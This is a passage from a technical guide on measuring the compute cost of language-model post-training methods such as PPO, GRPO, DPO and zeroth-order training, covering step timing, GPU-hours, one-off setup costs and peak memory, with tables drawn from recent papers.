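In mathematics, the best PPO version led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points at batch sizes of 4 and 16. In terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512. Batch sizes rose by factors of four, so a catch-up point reported as 1,024 could lie anywhere between 256 and 1,024. The terminal results are less certain than the mathematics results because they come from one training seed, and their error bars reflect only variation between repeated evaluations.

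The critic helped more on longer tasks. On Pendulum, a control task, the batch size at which GRPO overtook the most critic-reliant PPO rose from 4 with 5-action episodes to 256 with 25-action episodes and 65,536 with 200-action episodes. One reward has to cover more actions in a longer episode, and GRPO's measured noise scale rose accordingly.

PPO's critic saved more compute than it used when batches were small. In terminal tasks, PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512 with about a quarter of the compute (91 GPU-hours against 342). At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO with a batch size of 1,024 had the highest average score of any run, although PPO was within 0.2 points at the same batch size.

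These GPU-hours are estimates for an efficient system, not the time the runs took. Wei and colleagues added up the GPU time for generating responses, training the policy, training the critic and copying new weights to the generation engine. For the mathematics runs, they measured generation time directly. In the terminal runs, generation and training ran at the same time on separate GPUs, and either could be left waiting for the other. They therefore replayed 192 rollouts, found the highest speed that one GPU could sustain (1,583 tokens per second), and used that speed to calculate every run's generation time. The replay included the average wait for each command to finish.

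The estimates exclude idle time, evaluation and the critic's initial training, which took about 50 GPU-hours for the terminal tasks. All the PPO runs shared that critic, but someone training a single model would have to add the full 50 hours to PPO's 91. The total, about 141 GPU-hours, is still less than half of GRPO's 342.

The critics were also given information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer. A critic trained on preferences would usually have no correct answer to use. This may not matter much, since critics without the extra information gave mathematics accuracy within 0.9 points of those with it at every batch size tested.

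### Why zeroth-order steps are small

Zeroth-order methods have a much more severe noise problem. SPSA, the estimator introduced earlier, measures the objective J with the weights shifted by a small amount ε each way along a random direction z. If g is the gradient, then

J(weights + εz) ≈ J(weights) + ε(z·g) + curvature term

J(weights − εz) ≈ J(weights) − ε(z·g) + curvature term

Here z·g is the sum of the products of matching entries in z and g. The curvature term is the same in both lines, so subtracting the second from the first cancels it. Dividing the difference by 2ε leaves z·g, which is the slope of the objective along z. SPSA multiplies this number by z to estimate the gradient.

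Suppose a model has two weights and a true gradient of (3, 4). The slope along the direction (1, 1) is 7, so the estimate is (7, 7). The slope along (1, −1) is −1, so the estimate is (−1, 1). Both estimates are well off, but their average is exactly (3, 4). In general, SPSA is right on average, but its individual estimates are noisy.

A random direction in a model with d weights has a typical cosine of about 1/√d with the gradient, or 0.00003 for a billion weights. Averaging the estimates from n directions raises the cosine to about √(n/(d + n)), so reaching even 0.1 in a model of that size would take about ten million directions and twice as many forward passes. The squared length of a single-direction estimate also averages d times that of the true gradient. In the standard analysis, this requires a learning rate d times smaller, which reduces the guaranteed improvement per step by the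 same factor.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* argues that this analysis is too pessimistic for pretrained models. If the loss curves sharply along only a few directions and is nearly flat along the rest, most of a random step barely affects the loss, so the learning rate can be much higher. The slowdown then depends on the *effective rank*, roughly the number of sharply curved directions, rather than the number of weights.

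The evidence for a low effective rank in large language models is indirect, because measuring the rank itself would take too much computation. In the paper's experiments, training a small set of added weights was not much faster than training the whole model. It should have been much faster if the number of weights set the speed.

On supervised tasks such as classification and question answering, the zeroth-order runs took 20,000 steps, 32 times as many as the 625 for backpropagation. For a 30-billion-parameter model, each zeroth-order step was 7.74 times as fast and used an eighth as many GPUs, so a full run would take about half the GPU-hours but roughly four times the elapsed time.

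Sources disagree on how many directions each step should average. Brief trials in the forward-pass paper favoured a single direction. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) found that, for the same compute, larger batches and many directions worked better than many steps. Because the number of directions varies, a figure for improvement per zeroth-order step needs to come with the number of forward passes.

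Preference methods can also reduce the number of directions that affect the update. The method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* perturbs only the model's output layer and discards small entries in the estimated update. Its convergence guarantee assumes that a small share of the weights accounts for most of the gradient. In ZOPrO, sampling responses adds another source of noise.

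### Training on older responses

Making many updates from one round of generation saves time but means the later updates use stale data. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) measured this trade-off on mathematics problems with an answer checker, defining *staleness* as the number of updates made from one round of generation. Standard GRPO had a staleness of 4, so 4,096 updates required 1,024 rounds of generation. At a staleness of 1,024, the same number of updates required only four rounds.

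All the runs trained on the same number of responses and used each response once. The time saved came from switching less often between generation and training, and from having more GPU memory free during generation.

When staleness is high, the policy drifts away from the one that wrote the responses. GRPO normally clips a token's contribution once its probability has changed by more than about 20%, so after hundreds of updates the clipping blocks much of the useful signal. When Tian and colleagues loosened the clipping, the policy learned quickly at first and then collapsed. They traced the collapse to responses with negative advantages that the policy was still being trained to avoid after it had already made them extremely unlikely. Their method, μ-GRPO, loosens the clipping but skips a response with a negative advantage once any of its tokens is less than a ten-thousandth as likely as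 when it was generated.

Each cell gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, followed by training time on four GPUs:

| Model | GRPO, staleness 4 | GRPO, staleness 1,024 | μ-GRPO, staleness 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6%, 22.7 h | 18.3%, 19.3 h | 22.9%, 18.6 h |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3%, 23.7 h | 41.8%, 17.9 h | 48.0%, 18.1 h |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5%, 20.5 h | 25.5%, 13.3 h | 29.7%, 12.4 h |
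| Qwen3-8B | 50.3%, 58.2 h | 41.2%, 23.6 h | 48.2%, 25.9 h |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1%, 61.9 h | 60.2%, 54.5 h | 68.6%, 51.3 h |

Every run made 4,096 updates, so the differences in accuracy show how staleness affected the average gain per update. Ordinary GRPO lost between 4.0 and 9.1 points to staleness. μ-GRPO recovered the loss on four of the five models, and standard GRPO took 1.53 times as long on average. On Qwen3-8B, μ-GRPO finished 2.1 points lower than standard GRPO in less than half the time. The table doesn't give standard GRPO's accuracy after 26 hours, which we would need to choose between them at that time budget.

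The smallest gaps in accuracy are weak evidence because Tian and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks on which they report accuracy, and they give no error bars. There also seems to be a limit to how stale responses can be and still be useful. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 45.7% when all the responses were generated at the start, compared with 48.0% when they were generated in four rounds.

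In another test, Tian and colleagues generated a single fixed set of responses and varied the batch size. Batches of 32 prompts allowed 1,259 updates and reached 44.2%, while batches of 256 allowed 157 updates and reached 41.9%. The benefit of the extra updates outweighed the harm from staleness. However, part of the gap may be due to the learning rate. They list a single rate for their experiments, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that the larger batches needed a higher one.

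Stale data can also make gradients noisier. Many methods reweight old responses by how much more or less likely the current policy is to write them than the old one was. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a few responses can then receive very large weights and dominate the update, which has the same effect as a smaller batch. Their method lowers the learning rate when this happens. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids these weights, and its accuracy stayed between 46.3% and 46.6% as staleness rose from 8 to 128 updates.

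Training on the same response more than once can increase improvement per sample. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a method that can reuse earlier responses matched or beat GRPO on mathematics and coding with fewer new samples. Reusing responses could save time when generating a response takes much longer than training on it, even if each update achieves less.

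## Measuring wall-clock time

It helps to decide what the clock covers before timing two methods, because the choice can favour one of them. If one method takes 30 seconds per update and another takes 8, the second is 3.75 times as fast. A 60-second evaluation after every ten updates adds 6 seconds per update to both, and including it reduces the ratio to 2.6. Because the experimenter chooses how often to evaluate, it makes sense to leave evaluation out for every method, along with logging and saving checkpoints, as the study of dense rewards did. Other studies report training hours that include validation, so the two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

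Wall-clock time includes any work that a method needs in order to train, even if it looks like evaluation. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh et al., 2026) describes a method that estimates a range of plausible rewards for each response. To keep the ranges accurate as the policy changes, the method samples extra responses to unlabelled problems at every update, but never trains on them. Over a run it generates 57,600 of these, compared with 37,120 responses to unlabelled problems that it does train on. Timing only the responses used for training would miss much of the work.

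### Taking the measurement

A program queues operations on the GPU and continues without waiting for them to finish. If it reads the clock straight after requesting a forward pass, it records only the time taken to make the request, and the computation time is counted in whichever later stage has to wait for a result. The program should therefore wait for the GPU to finish all queued operations before it reads the clock at the start and end of each stage. In PyTorch, `torch.cuda.synchronize()` does this. With several GPUs, the program should wait for all of them, since the slowest determines when the next stage can begin.

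Waiting for the GPU to finish slows the run slightly, because the program can't prepare the next operations in the meantime. It is best to synchronise only between stages, and to time one run without stage timers to measure the slowdown they cause.

The first few steps are usually slower than the rest because libraries compile code and reserve memory, and a system that overlaps generation with training starts with no finished responses to train on. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the speed of its training framework as an average over steps 2 to 10, leaving out the first. Dropping warm-up steps gives a better estimate of a typical step's time, but a total for the whole run should still include them. For the remaining steps, the mean is more suitable than the median because it accounts for occasional very slow steps, which also add to the total.

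Four stages need separate timers: generating responses, scoring them, updating the policy, and copying the new weights to the engine that generates responses. Each timer should record when its stage starts and ends as well as how long it lasts. If stages overlap, their durations add up to more than the elapsed time, and only the start and end times show by how much.

### From stage times to step time

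If each stage waits for the one before it, the step time is a sum:

step time = generation + scoring + update + weight transfer

If the stages run at the same time on different hardware, the longest one sets the pace:

step time ≈ longest stage + anything that cannot overlap

Weight transfer often belongs to the second term. In Hu and colleagues' system, for instance, generation pauses briefly while the new weights arrive.

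Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, timed both arrangements. They trained models on instruction following, writing and decision support, with a language model as the evaluator. The evaluator checks each response against a list of criteria written in advance for that prompt, and also gives an overall mark. This setting is closer to preference optimisation than mathematics is, although it uses no human preference labels. The table compares it with a simple rule-based reward, in seconds per step:

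| Reward | Generation and scoring | Rest of the step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 154 | 159 | 313 |
| Qwen3.5 evaluator, after generation | 156 + 247 | 160 | 563 |
| Qwen3.5 evaluator, overlapped with generation | 291 | 158 | 449 |
| Faster Qwen3 evaluator, overlapped | 179 | 158 | 337 |

The second row is an exact sum. In the third, scoring takes longer than generation, so the formula gives 247 seconds for the two together. They took 291, probably because the evaluator cannot start until the first responses are finished. With the faster evaluator, most of the scoring happens during generation, and the step is only 7.7% longer than with rules.

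A conventional reward model would probably take much less time than either evaluator. It processes each response once, whereas these evaluators assess every criterion separately and generate reasoning for the more important ones.

Hu and colleagues generated responses and updated the model at the same time. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs and tested it on mathematics, so the result doesn't involve learned preferences. Synchronous training took 164.77 hours for 12,000 updates, or about 49 seconds each, while asynchronous training took 68.55 hours, or about 21 seconds each. After 6,000 updates, accuracy was 48.91% with synchronous training and 48.80% with asynchronous, so training on slightly stale responses had not visibly reduced accuracy by then. If both runs kept a steady pace, the synchronous run reached that point after about 82 hours and the asynchronous run after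 about 34.

This is a speed-up of 2.4 times, more than overlap alone can explain. Overlapping the two stages of a step can at best halve its time, because the longer stage takes at least half of it. The rest of the gain comes from not waiting for the slowest response. A synchronous step can't finish until its last response is complete, while an asynchronous trainer takes whichever groups are ready. For an asynchronous system, the generation time in the formula should therefore be the average time to produce a batch's worth of responses.

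Overlap also affects which improvements are worth making. On a 35-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues cut generation from 329 to 64 seconds with speculative decoding, in which a small part of the model drafts several tokens and the full model checks them in one pass. Separately, they moved the optimiser's data off the GPU to free memory, which lengthened the update from 213 to 251 seconds. Treating generation and the update as the only stages, the two formulas give these step times in seconds:

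| Changes made | One stage after the other | Fully overlapped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 542 | 329 |
| Optimiser data moved | 580 | 329 |
| Faster generation | 277 | 213 |
| Both | 315 | 251 |

When generation is slow and fully overlaps with the update, moving the optimiser's data adds no time because the update still finishes first. When generation is fast, the same change adds 38 seconds. The effect on total time therefore can't be predicted from the time of one stage alone.

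### Elapsed time and GPU-hours

Extra GPUs can shorten a run without reducing the resources it uses. Lee and colleagues compared Range-GRPO with UARM by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, first on mathematics problems with known answers and then on a mixture of those and unlabelled questions. For the unlabelled questions, both methods estimate whether an answer is correct, so the rewards are again unrelated to preferences. Training took 16.3 hours with Range-GRPO and 16.4 with UARM, which is too small a difference to show that either is faster when each was run only once.

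The two methods used different numbers of GPUs in the second phase. Range-GRPO ran on four, which alternated between the policy and a judge model. UARM used four for the policy and a fifth for its reward model. The phase lasted 10.0 hours for Range-GRPO and 9.9 for UARM, or 40 and 49.5 GPU-hours respectively. The fifth GPU may have been idle for much of that time, but it still counts because nobody else could use it.

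An evaluator can increase GPU-hours far more than elapsed time. Weng and colleagues usually trained the policy on 16 GPUs and ran the evaluator on another 16. If their timed runs used the same arrangement, a step took 1.4 GPU-hours with rules and 4.0 with the overlapped Qwen3.5 evaluator, nearly three times as many, although elapsed time rose by only 43%. The faster evaluator added only 7.7% to elapsed time but would have more than doubled the GPU-hours. Weng and colleagues report totals of 672 to 1,728 GPU-hours for their main runs, but these exclude the evaluator's GPUs because several runs shared them.

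Someone who owns a fixed set of GPUs and has a deadline should compare elapsed times on those GPUs, while someone who rents GPUs by the hour should compare GPU-hours. The two measures rank the methods the same way if both methods reserve the same number of GPUs throughout.

### One-off costs

Some work happens once, before training starts, such as training a reward model or PPO's critic, or generating and labelling the pairs for offline DPO. A method's measured time should include this work if a new user would have to repeat it. DPO's time should therefore include generating pairs specially for the experiment, but not generating pairs that are already available in a public dataset.

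Preparing UARM's reward model took another 2.6 hours, bringing the method's elapsed time to 19.0 hours. The next table compares UARM with TraPO, a third method in Lee and colleagues' study. TraPO needs no reward model but generates responses to the unlabelled questions from the beginning. Its times are for the faster of two versions. Lee and colleagues give GPU counts only for the second phase, so the GPU-hours are calculated on the assumption that the first phase and UARM's preparation each used four GPUs.

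| Costs counted | UARM | TraPO |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed hours, training only | 16.4 | 19.7 |
| Elapsed hours, with preparation | 19.0 | 19.7 |
| GPU-hours, training only | 75.5 | 78.8 |
| GPU-hours, with preparation | 85.9 | 78.8 |
| GPU-hours, preparation shared by four runs | 78.1 | 78.8 |

UARM is ahead of TraPO in every row except the fourth. If all the GPU-hours for its reward model are counted against a single run, UARM uses more than TraPO, and it takes at least four runs to make up the difference. The result also depends on the number of GPUs assumed for preparation, since UARM would stay ahead with only one. The margins are too small to show which method uses fewer GPU-hours.

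Dividing the time spent training a reward model or critic among several runs is reasonable only if those runs can all use the same model. A search over learning rates can use one reward model throughout. UARM trains its reward model on responses from the initial policy, so a project that starts from a different policy may need a new reward model. The 50 GPU-hours of critic training in Wei and colleagues' terminal tasks would come to 10 per run if five runs used the same critic.

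Preparation can take as many GPU-hours as training. When Weng and colleagues had an open-weight model write the scoring criteria for 1,865 prompts, it took about six hours on 16 GPUs. At that rate, their training set of nearly 13,000 prompts would take about 670 GPU-hours, as many as they used to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. For their training runs they instead used GPT-5 through OpenAI's paid service, which wrote criteria for the same 1,865 prompts in about ten minutes. This added nothing to their own GPU-hours, but it still used someone's GPUs and cost money, so a paper that uses such a service should report the charge.

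Even setup time that every method needs can change a ranking by reward rate. Suppose method A gains 0.10 in reward in two hours and method B gains 0.20 in five. A's rate is higher, at 0.05 per hour against 0.04. If both first need a reward model that takes three hours to train, A's rate falls to 0.020 and B's to 0.025. The extra three hours wouldn't change which method reaches a given reward first, because they are added to both. Listing one-off times separately is clearer and lets readers add the ones that apply to them.

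### Why some times are not comparable

Different software can run the same algorithm at different speeds. Hu and colleagues timed their framework against another, slime, with the same model, data and number of GPUs. A step took 119.4 seconds in their framework and 109.5 in slime. The two use different generation engines and training libraries, and they overlap the stages differently. A comparison that ran one method in each framework could therefore show a difference of about 8% caused by the software alone. That figure is uncertain, because slime's three runs had a standard deviation of 10.3 seconds, about the size of the gap. A single setting can make a much larger difference, since speculative decoding changed generation time by a factor of five.

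Response length is harder to control because it changes during training. Lee and colleagues ran TraPO twice on the same hardware, changing only how strongly it encourages varied output. In one run, responses to unlabelled questions averaged 2,244 tokens and the second phase took 10.6 hours. In the other, they averaged 553 tokens and the phase took 7.0 hours.

Length matters especially for methods that shorten responses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *QLPO*, generate 16 responses to each prompt and train on eight of them, favouring correct responses that are short and incorrect ones that are long. They used mathematics problems with checked answers. The policy learns to write less, so both generation and updates get faster as training goes on. The table shows total training time relative to GRPO with eight responses, and the average length of the trained models' responses on five benchmarks:

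| Model | Method | Relative time | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | GRPO, 8 responses | 1.00 | 12,419 |
| | GRPO, 16 responses | 2.13 | 14,734 |
| | QLPO, 16 generated, 8 used | 1.04 | 8,090 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO, 8 responses | 1.00 | 2,095 |
| | GRPO, 16 responses | 1.74 | 2,315 |
| | QLPO, 16 generated, 8 used | 1.13 | 1,071 |

Across five models, QLPO took between 0.916 and 1.163 times as long as GRPO with eight responses, even though it generated twice as many. Training on only half of them saves time from the first step, but the savings from shorter responses build up gradually, so a timing test at the start of a run would miss most of them.

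Multiplying an early step time by the number of steps can give a badly wrong total, because step times can change during a run. If one method's steps shorten steadily from 70 seconds to 40 over a run of 1,000, while another method's always take 55, both runs take the same total time. But the first method looks 25% slower over the first 100 steps and 25% faster over the last 100. Weng and colleagues averaged their step times over the first 100 steps, while their full runs took about 800.

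Hardware affects the ratio between two methods' times as well as the times themselves. Generation speed usually depends most on how fast a GPU can read its memory, while update speed depends more on how fast it does arithmetic. Chen and colleagues used Nvidia H20 GPUs, which do far less arithmetic per second than the H100 but read memory slightly faster. Extra responses therefore take relatively little time to generate on an H20 and relatively long to train on. This favours QLPO, which generates 16 responses and trains on eight, so it might compare less well with GRPO on H100s.

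Some papers time only one stage. *Rethinking Local Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes LoPT, which stops the training objective's gradient halfway down the network. This shortens the backward pass, and the lower half learns from a simpler task, reconstructing its own input. In GRPO training on school mathematics with checked answers, LoPT cut update time by 7 to 21%, with the largest reduction on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from 2.10 to 1.65 seconds. These figures exclude generation, which LoPT doesn't change.

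The saving on a full step is smaller. If generating and scoring the responses took eight seconds, the Llama model's step would fall from 10.10 seconds to 9.65, a saving of 4.5%. If generation overlapped with the update and took longer than the update, LoPT would save no time.

### When equal steps mean equal time

Sometimes a comparison by steps is already a comparison by time. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, developed an alternative to PPO called KLQ and tested both on summarising Reddit posts and on dialogue, with learned reward models. KLQ predicts how much penalised reward will follow from each token, and trains that prediction to match an estimate based on the actual outcome. The prediction is

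value of a token = β × log(policy's probability ÷ reference's probability) + value of the text so far

An extra output layer on the policy network estimates the last term. Because the policy's own probability appears in the formula, correcting the prediction also changes the policy.

KLQ and PPO go through the same stages with the same networks. They differ only in the loss formula, which takes almost no time to compute compared with the passes through the networks, so Brown and colleagues describe the compute per update as equal. KLQ did about as well as PPO on the penalised reward, and a language model judge preferred its responses more often. Since the updates require the same compute, KLQ's higher win rate should also hold at equal time.

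This shortcut works only if the two policies write responses of similar length. If one learned to write twice as much, its steps would take longer even though the algorithm did the same operations. Logging the average response length is enough to check this.

### What to report

At a minimum, a paper that compares methods by time should give:

- the model of GPU and the number reserved in each phase, including those for reward models and judges
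- the training framework, the generation engine, and settings that affect speed, such as batch size and maximum response length
- total elapsed time and GPU-hours for each method, with a statement of whether they include start-up, evaluation and checkpoints
- the mean time for each stage, which steps it covers, and which stages overlap
- average response length at several points in training
- each one-off cost on its own line, with the number of runs that share it
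- the number of timed runs and how much their times varied

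## Measuring peak memory

The weights, gradients and optimiser state of a method's networks take up roughly the same amount of memory throughout a run. Activations, logits and the generation cache grow with the number and length of the responses the GPU processes at once. An estimate that omits them can be too low by half.

### What occupies the memory

Training a parameter takes much more memory than storing it. In the usual mixed-precision set-up with the Adam optimiser, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. A network with a billion parameters therefore occupies 16 GB if the optimiser trains it and 2 GB if it stays frozen. If every network is that size, the methods need:

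| Method | Trained networks | Networks at 2 bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic: 32 GB | Reference, reward model: 4 GB | 36 GB |
| RLOO, GRPO | Policy: 16 GB | Reference, reward model: 4 GB | 20 GB |
| Offline DPO | Policy: 16 GB | Reference: 2 GB | 18 GB |
| Zeroth-order | None with gradients | Policy, reference, reward model: 6 GB | 6 GB |

Replacing the reward model with an answer checker would save 2 GB in every row except offline DPO's. The zeroth-order policy takes only 2 GB because the method stores no gradient or optimiser state and can regenerate each random direction from a seed instead of storing it. ZOPrO also needs a record of how the policy changed in the previous iteration, which could take another 2 GB.

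The remaining memory depends on the text. For example, a model with 16 layers, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a hidden width of 2,048 (the number of values each layer uses to represent a token) has about a billion parameters. An update might process eight responses at once, each 1,024 tokens long including the prompt.

*Logits* are the scores that the model gives to every token in its vocabulary at every position. At 4 bytes each, they take

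8 × 1,024 × 128,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 4.2 GB

Backpropagation needs a gradient of the same size, which brings the total to 8.4 GB, more than the zeroth-order method's three networks combined.

*Activations* are the intermediate results that a backward pass needs from each layer. Katti, Sifaou and colleagues (2025), in *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization*, give a formula for their size. With 2-byte numbers, and with code that doesn't store the attention scores between every pair of tokens, it comes to 34 bytes per token, per layer, per unit of hidden width:

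8 × 1,024 × 16 × 2,048 × 34 bytes ≈ 9.1 GB

A zeroth-order method can discard a layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them, so it needs about a sixteenth of this, or 0.6 GB.

The *generation cache* stores earlier results so that the policy doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. By the formula in Besta and colleagues, it holds two numbers per token, per layer, per unit of hidden width, which comes to 0.13 GB per response here. The cache for 64 responses generated at once takes 8.6 GB. Many recent models need less because their attention heads share part of the cache.

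If generation and updates alternate, the cache and the activations don't occupy memory at the same time. RLOO would then need 28.6 GB during generation and up to 37.5 GB during an update, so its memory use would peak during the update. The zeroth-order method would need 14.6 GB during generation and 10.8 GB to evaluate the objective, so its peak would come during generation. Asynchronous training on shared GPUs would need enough memory for both phases at once.

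### Taking the measurement

PyTorch reports two memory figures for a run, and the GPU driver reports a third. *Allocated* memory is what the program's tensors occupy. *Reserved* memory also includes freed blocks that PyTorch keeps for reuse. The driver's figure, which `nvidia-smi` displays, adds the memory used by the GPU's runtime software and by every other process on the GPU. A run might show 22 GB allocated, 27 GB reserved and 28 GB in `nvidia-smi`.

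Allocated memory is usually the best figure for comparing methods, because the amount PyTorch keeps for reuse depends on the order in which tensors are allocated and freed. But a run with 22 GB allocated may still fail on a 24 GB GPU if the free memory is split into gaps too small for the next tensor. The figure also excludes memory used by libraries and processes outside PyTorch's allocator, which can include the engine that generates responses. A direct test of whether a method fits is to run it on a smaller GPU, or to cap the memory PyTorch may use, and see whether it finishes.

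A program can find which phase sets the peak by calling `torch.cuda.reset_peak_memory_stats()` at the start of each phase and reading `torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated()` at the end. Adam creates its running averages at the first update, so a reading taken before then is too low. A short test can also miss the peak if the policy later generates longer responses. Recording the peak over the whole run is safer, as is testing a batch of maximum-length responses.

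Some papers subtract the memory that the networks occupy. In *GroupDPO*, a study of preference optimisation with groups of responses, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) run three warm-up steps, record the memory in use, and subtract it from the peak during the forward and backward passes. This isolates activations and gradients but makes percentage savings look larger. If a method cuts this overhead from 20 to 5 GB on top of 50 GB of weights and optimiser state, the overhead falls by 75% but the total peak falls by only 21%. Their measure also leaves out temporary memory that the optimiser uses while updating the weights.

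With several GPUs, the peak on one GPU can be much lower than the total. If a trainer copies PPO's 36 GB of networks to each of four GPUs, the total is 144 GB. If it splits them evenly, each GPU holds 9 GB and the total is 36 GB. Activations and caches add to these figures in both cases. The GPU with the highest peak runs out of memory first, so its figure is more useful than the average.

An inference engine can hide differences in peak memory between methods. Engines such as vLLM usually reserve a set share of GPU memory when they start, then fit the weights and cache into it. Suppose an engine reserves 60 GB of an 80 GB GPU and releases it before each update. The driver would show a peak of at least 60 GB for both RLOO and the zeroth-order method, although their updates need only 37.5 and 10.8 GB respectively. That peak reflects the experimenter's setting. A more informative report would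 give the update phase's peak separately, along with the smallest reservation at which generation still runs at full speed.

### Savings that come from the implementation

The same algorithm can need very different amounts of memory in different implementations. *Activation checkpointing* is the standard way to reduce the memory for a backward pass. As *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains, it stores only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. A common choice is to hold activations for about as many layers as the square root of the total. With 16 layers this means four, which cuts the 9.1 GB above to about 2.3 GB. Storing almost nothing would save more memory, but the trainer would have to recompute from the first layer for every layer in the backward pass, so computation would grow with the square of the depth.

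The recomputation in checkpointing takes roughly one extra forward pass, which adds a third to the arithmetic of an update. The update time can increase by less than that. Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Savings at What Cost?*, found that checkpointing made each iteration 16% longer on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Checkpointing doesn't change the gradient, apart from rounding, so improvement per step stays the same.

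*Adapters* reduce the memory needed for trained parameters. The best-known kind, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. If the adapter has 1% as many parameters as the model, it takes 0.16 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. The frozen weights can also serve as the reference model, because switching the adapter off restores the starting policy. The policy and reference together then take about 2.2 GB instead of 18 GB. Unlike checkpointing, LoRA restricts how the policy can change, so anyone who uses it has to measure improvement per step again.

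Training fewer parameters does little to reduce peak memory when activations take up most of it. When Katti and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on a reading task, restricting the updates to 1% of its weights lowered peak memory only from 24.0 to 20.9 GB.

In offline DPO, caching the reference model's log-probabilities, as Lambert advises, removes another 2 GB. The cache for 60,000 pairs takes about half a megabyte, at one 4-byte number per response. An online method can't do this in advance because it generates its responses during training.

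*Offloading* moves data to the computer's main memory while the GPU doesn't need it. Besta and colleagues point out that this works well for frozen networks, which have no gradients or optimiser state to move. But offloading frees more memory when applied to the trained networks. During generation, RLOO doesn't need Adam's averages or the precise copy of the weights, which together take 12 GB. At 25 GB per second, moving them takes about half a second each way.

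The next table shows memory use in GB for the billion-parameter example with several of these savings applied. Each row for a method keeps the savings from the rows above it. The update figures are upper limits, because some of the data may not be in memory at the same time.

| Implementation | Networks | During update | During generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, no savings | 20.0 | 37.5 | 28.6 |
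| + checkpointing | 20.0 | 30.7 | 28.6 |
| + logits for one response at a time | 20.0 | 23.3 | 28.6 |
| + LoRA | 4.2 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| Zeroth-order, no savings | 6.0 | 10.8 | 14.6 |
| + logits for one response at a time | 6.0 | 7.1 | 14.6 |
| + LoRA | 4.0 | 5.1 | 12.6 |

Without memory-saving techniques, peak memory is 37.5 GB for RLOO and 14.6 GB for the zeroth-order method. With all of the techniques applied, the peaks are nearly equal, at 12.7 and 12.6 GB, because both methods have to generate the same 64 responses. Using a smaller generation batch would then lower the peak more than removing the backward pass.

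### Before and after: GroupDPO

Leng and colleagues show how much rewriting one calculation can reduce memory. DPO's loss compares two responses, so a straightforward implementation keeps the activations of both until the backward pass. Their methods compare several preferred responses with several rejected ones, so with eight of each, such an implementation has to keep activations for all 16.

Their solution is easiest to see with one pair. Call β times a response's log-ratio its score, and let z be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The gradient of DPO's loss is then

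−(1 − σ(z)) × (gradient of chosen score − gradient of rejected score)

The factor 1 − σ(z) is a single number, which a first forward pass can compute without storing activations. The trainer can then run the forward and backward passes for one response at a time, multiplying each response's gradient by the factor with the right sign. At the first update z is zero, so the multipliers are −0.5 for the chosen response and +0.5 for the rejected one. In a larger group, each response gets a single multiplier that depends on all the others. RLOO and GRPO can process responses separately without the extra first pass, because they compute the advantages before the update begins.

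The team compared three ways of computing the same loss, in which every preferred response competes with every rejected one. They used a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on one 80 GB GPU, with checkpointing switched on throughout. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes and checkpointing as one more, the arithmetic for a group of 16 comes to:

| Implementation | Passes through a response | Forward passes' worth of arithmetic | Measured memory as groups grow |
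|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group at once | 16 | 64 | Rises steeply, often until the GPU runs out |
| One pair at a time | 128 | 512 | Roughly steady |
| Rewritten, one response at a time | 16, plus 16 without gradients | 80 | Low and nearly steady |

Processing pairs separately is slow because eight preferred and eight rejected responses make 64 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. The rewritten version takes only a little longer per step than the whole-group version.

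All three versions have the same gradient in exact arithmetic. In a check on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the gradients from the rewritten and whole-group versions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, and mostly above 0.98. Rounding and similar effects caused the differences. Most of the whole-group version's memory use was due to its code, so someone who measured only that version might wrongly conclude that group comparisons need a great deal of memory.

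### Building a memory-matched baseline

A zeroth-order method avoids storing activations, but checkpointing also avoids storing most of them. Crediting a zeroth-order method with savings over plain backpropagation is therefore misleading if the first-order method could have used checkpointing too. Panchal and colleagues reviewed six earlier studies of methods that avoid backpropagation and found that none had included backpropagation with checkpointing as a baseline. Their own study, which first appeared as *The Cost of Avoiding Backpropagation* (2025), includes it. Its tasks are supervised, such as sorting news articles and answering questions, and use no preference data.

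They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles with 4-bit weights and a very small adapter. With 40 articles per batch, plain backpropagation ran out of memory on a 48 GB GPU. The other methods fitted easily:

| Method | Peak memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain backpropagation | Over 48 GB | 94.2%, with smaller batches |
| Backpropagation with checkpointing | 11.7 GB | 94.2% |
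| Zeroth-order, one direction | 6.0 GB | 73.6% |
| Zeroth-order, ten directions in parallel | 17.3 GB | 86.7% |

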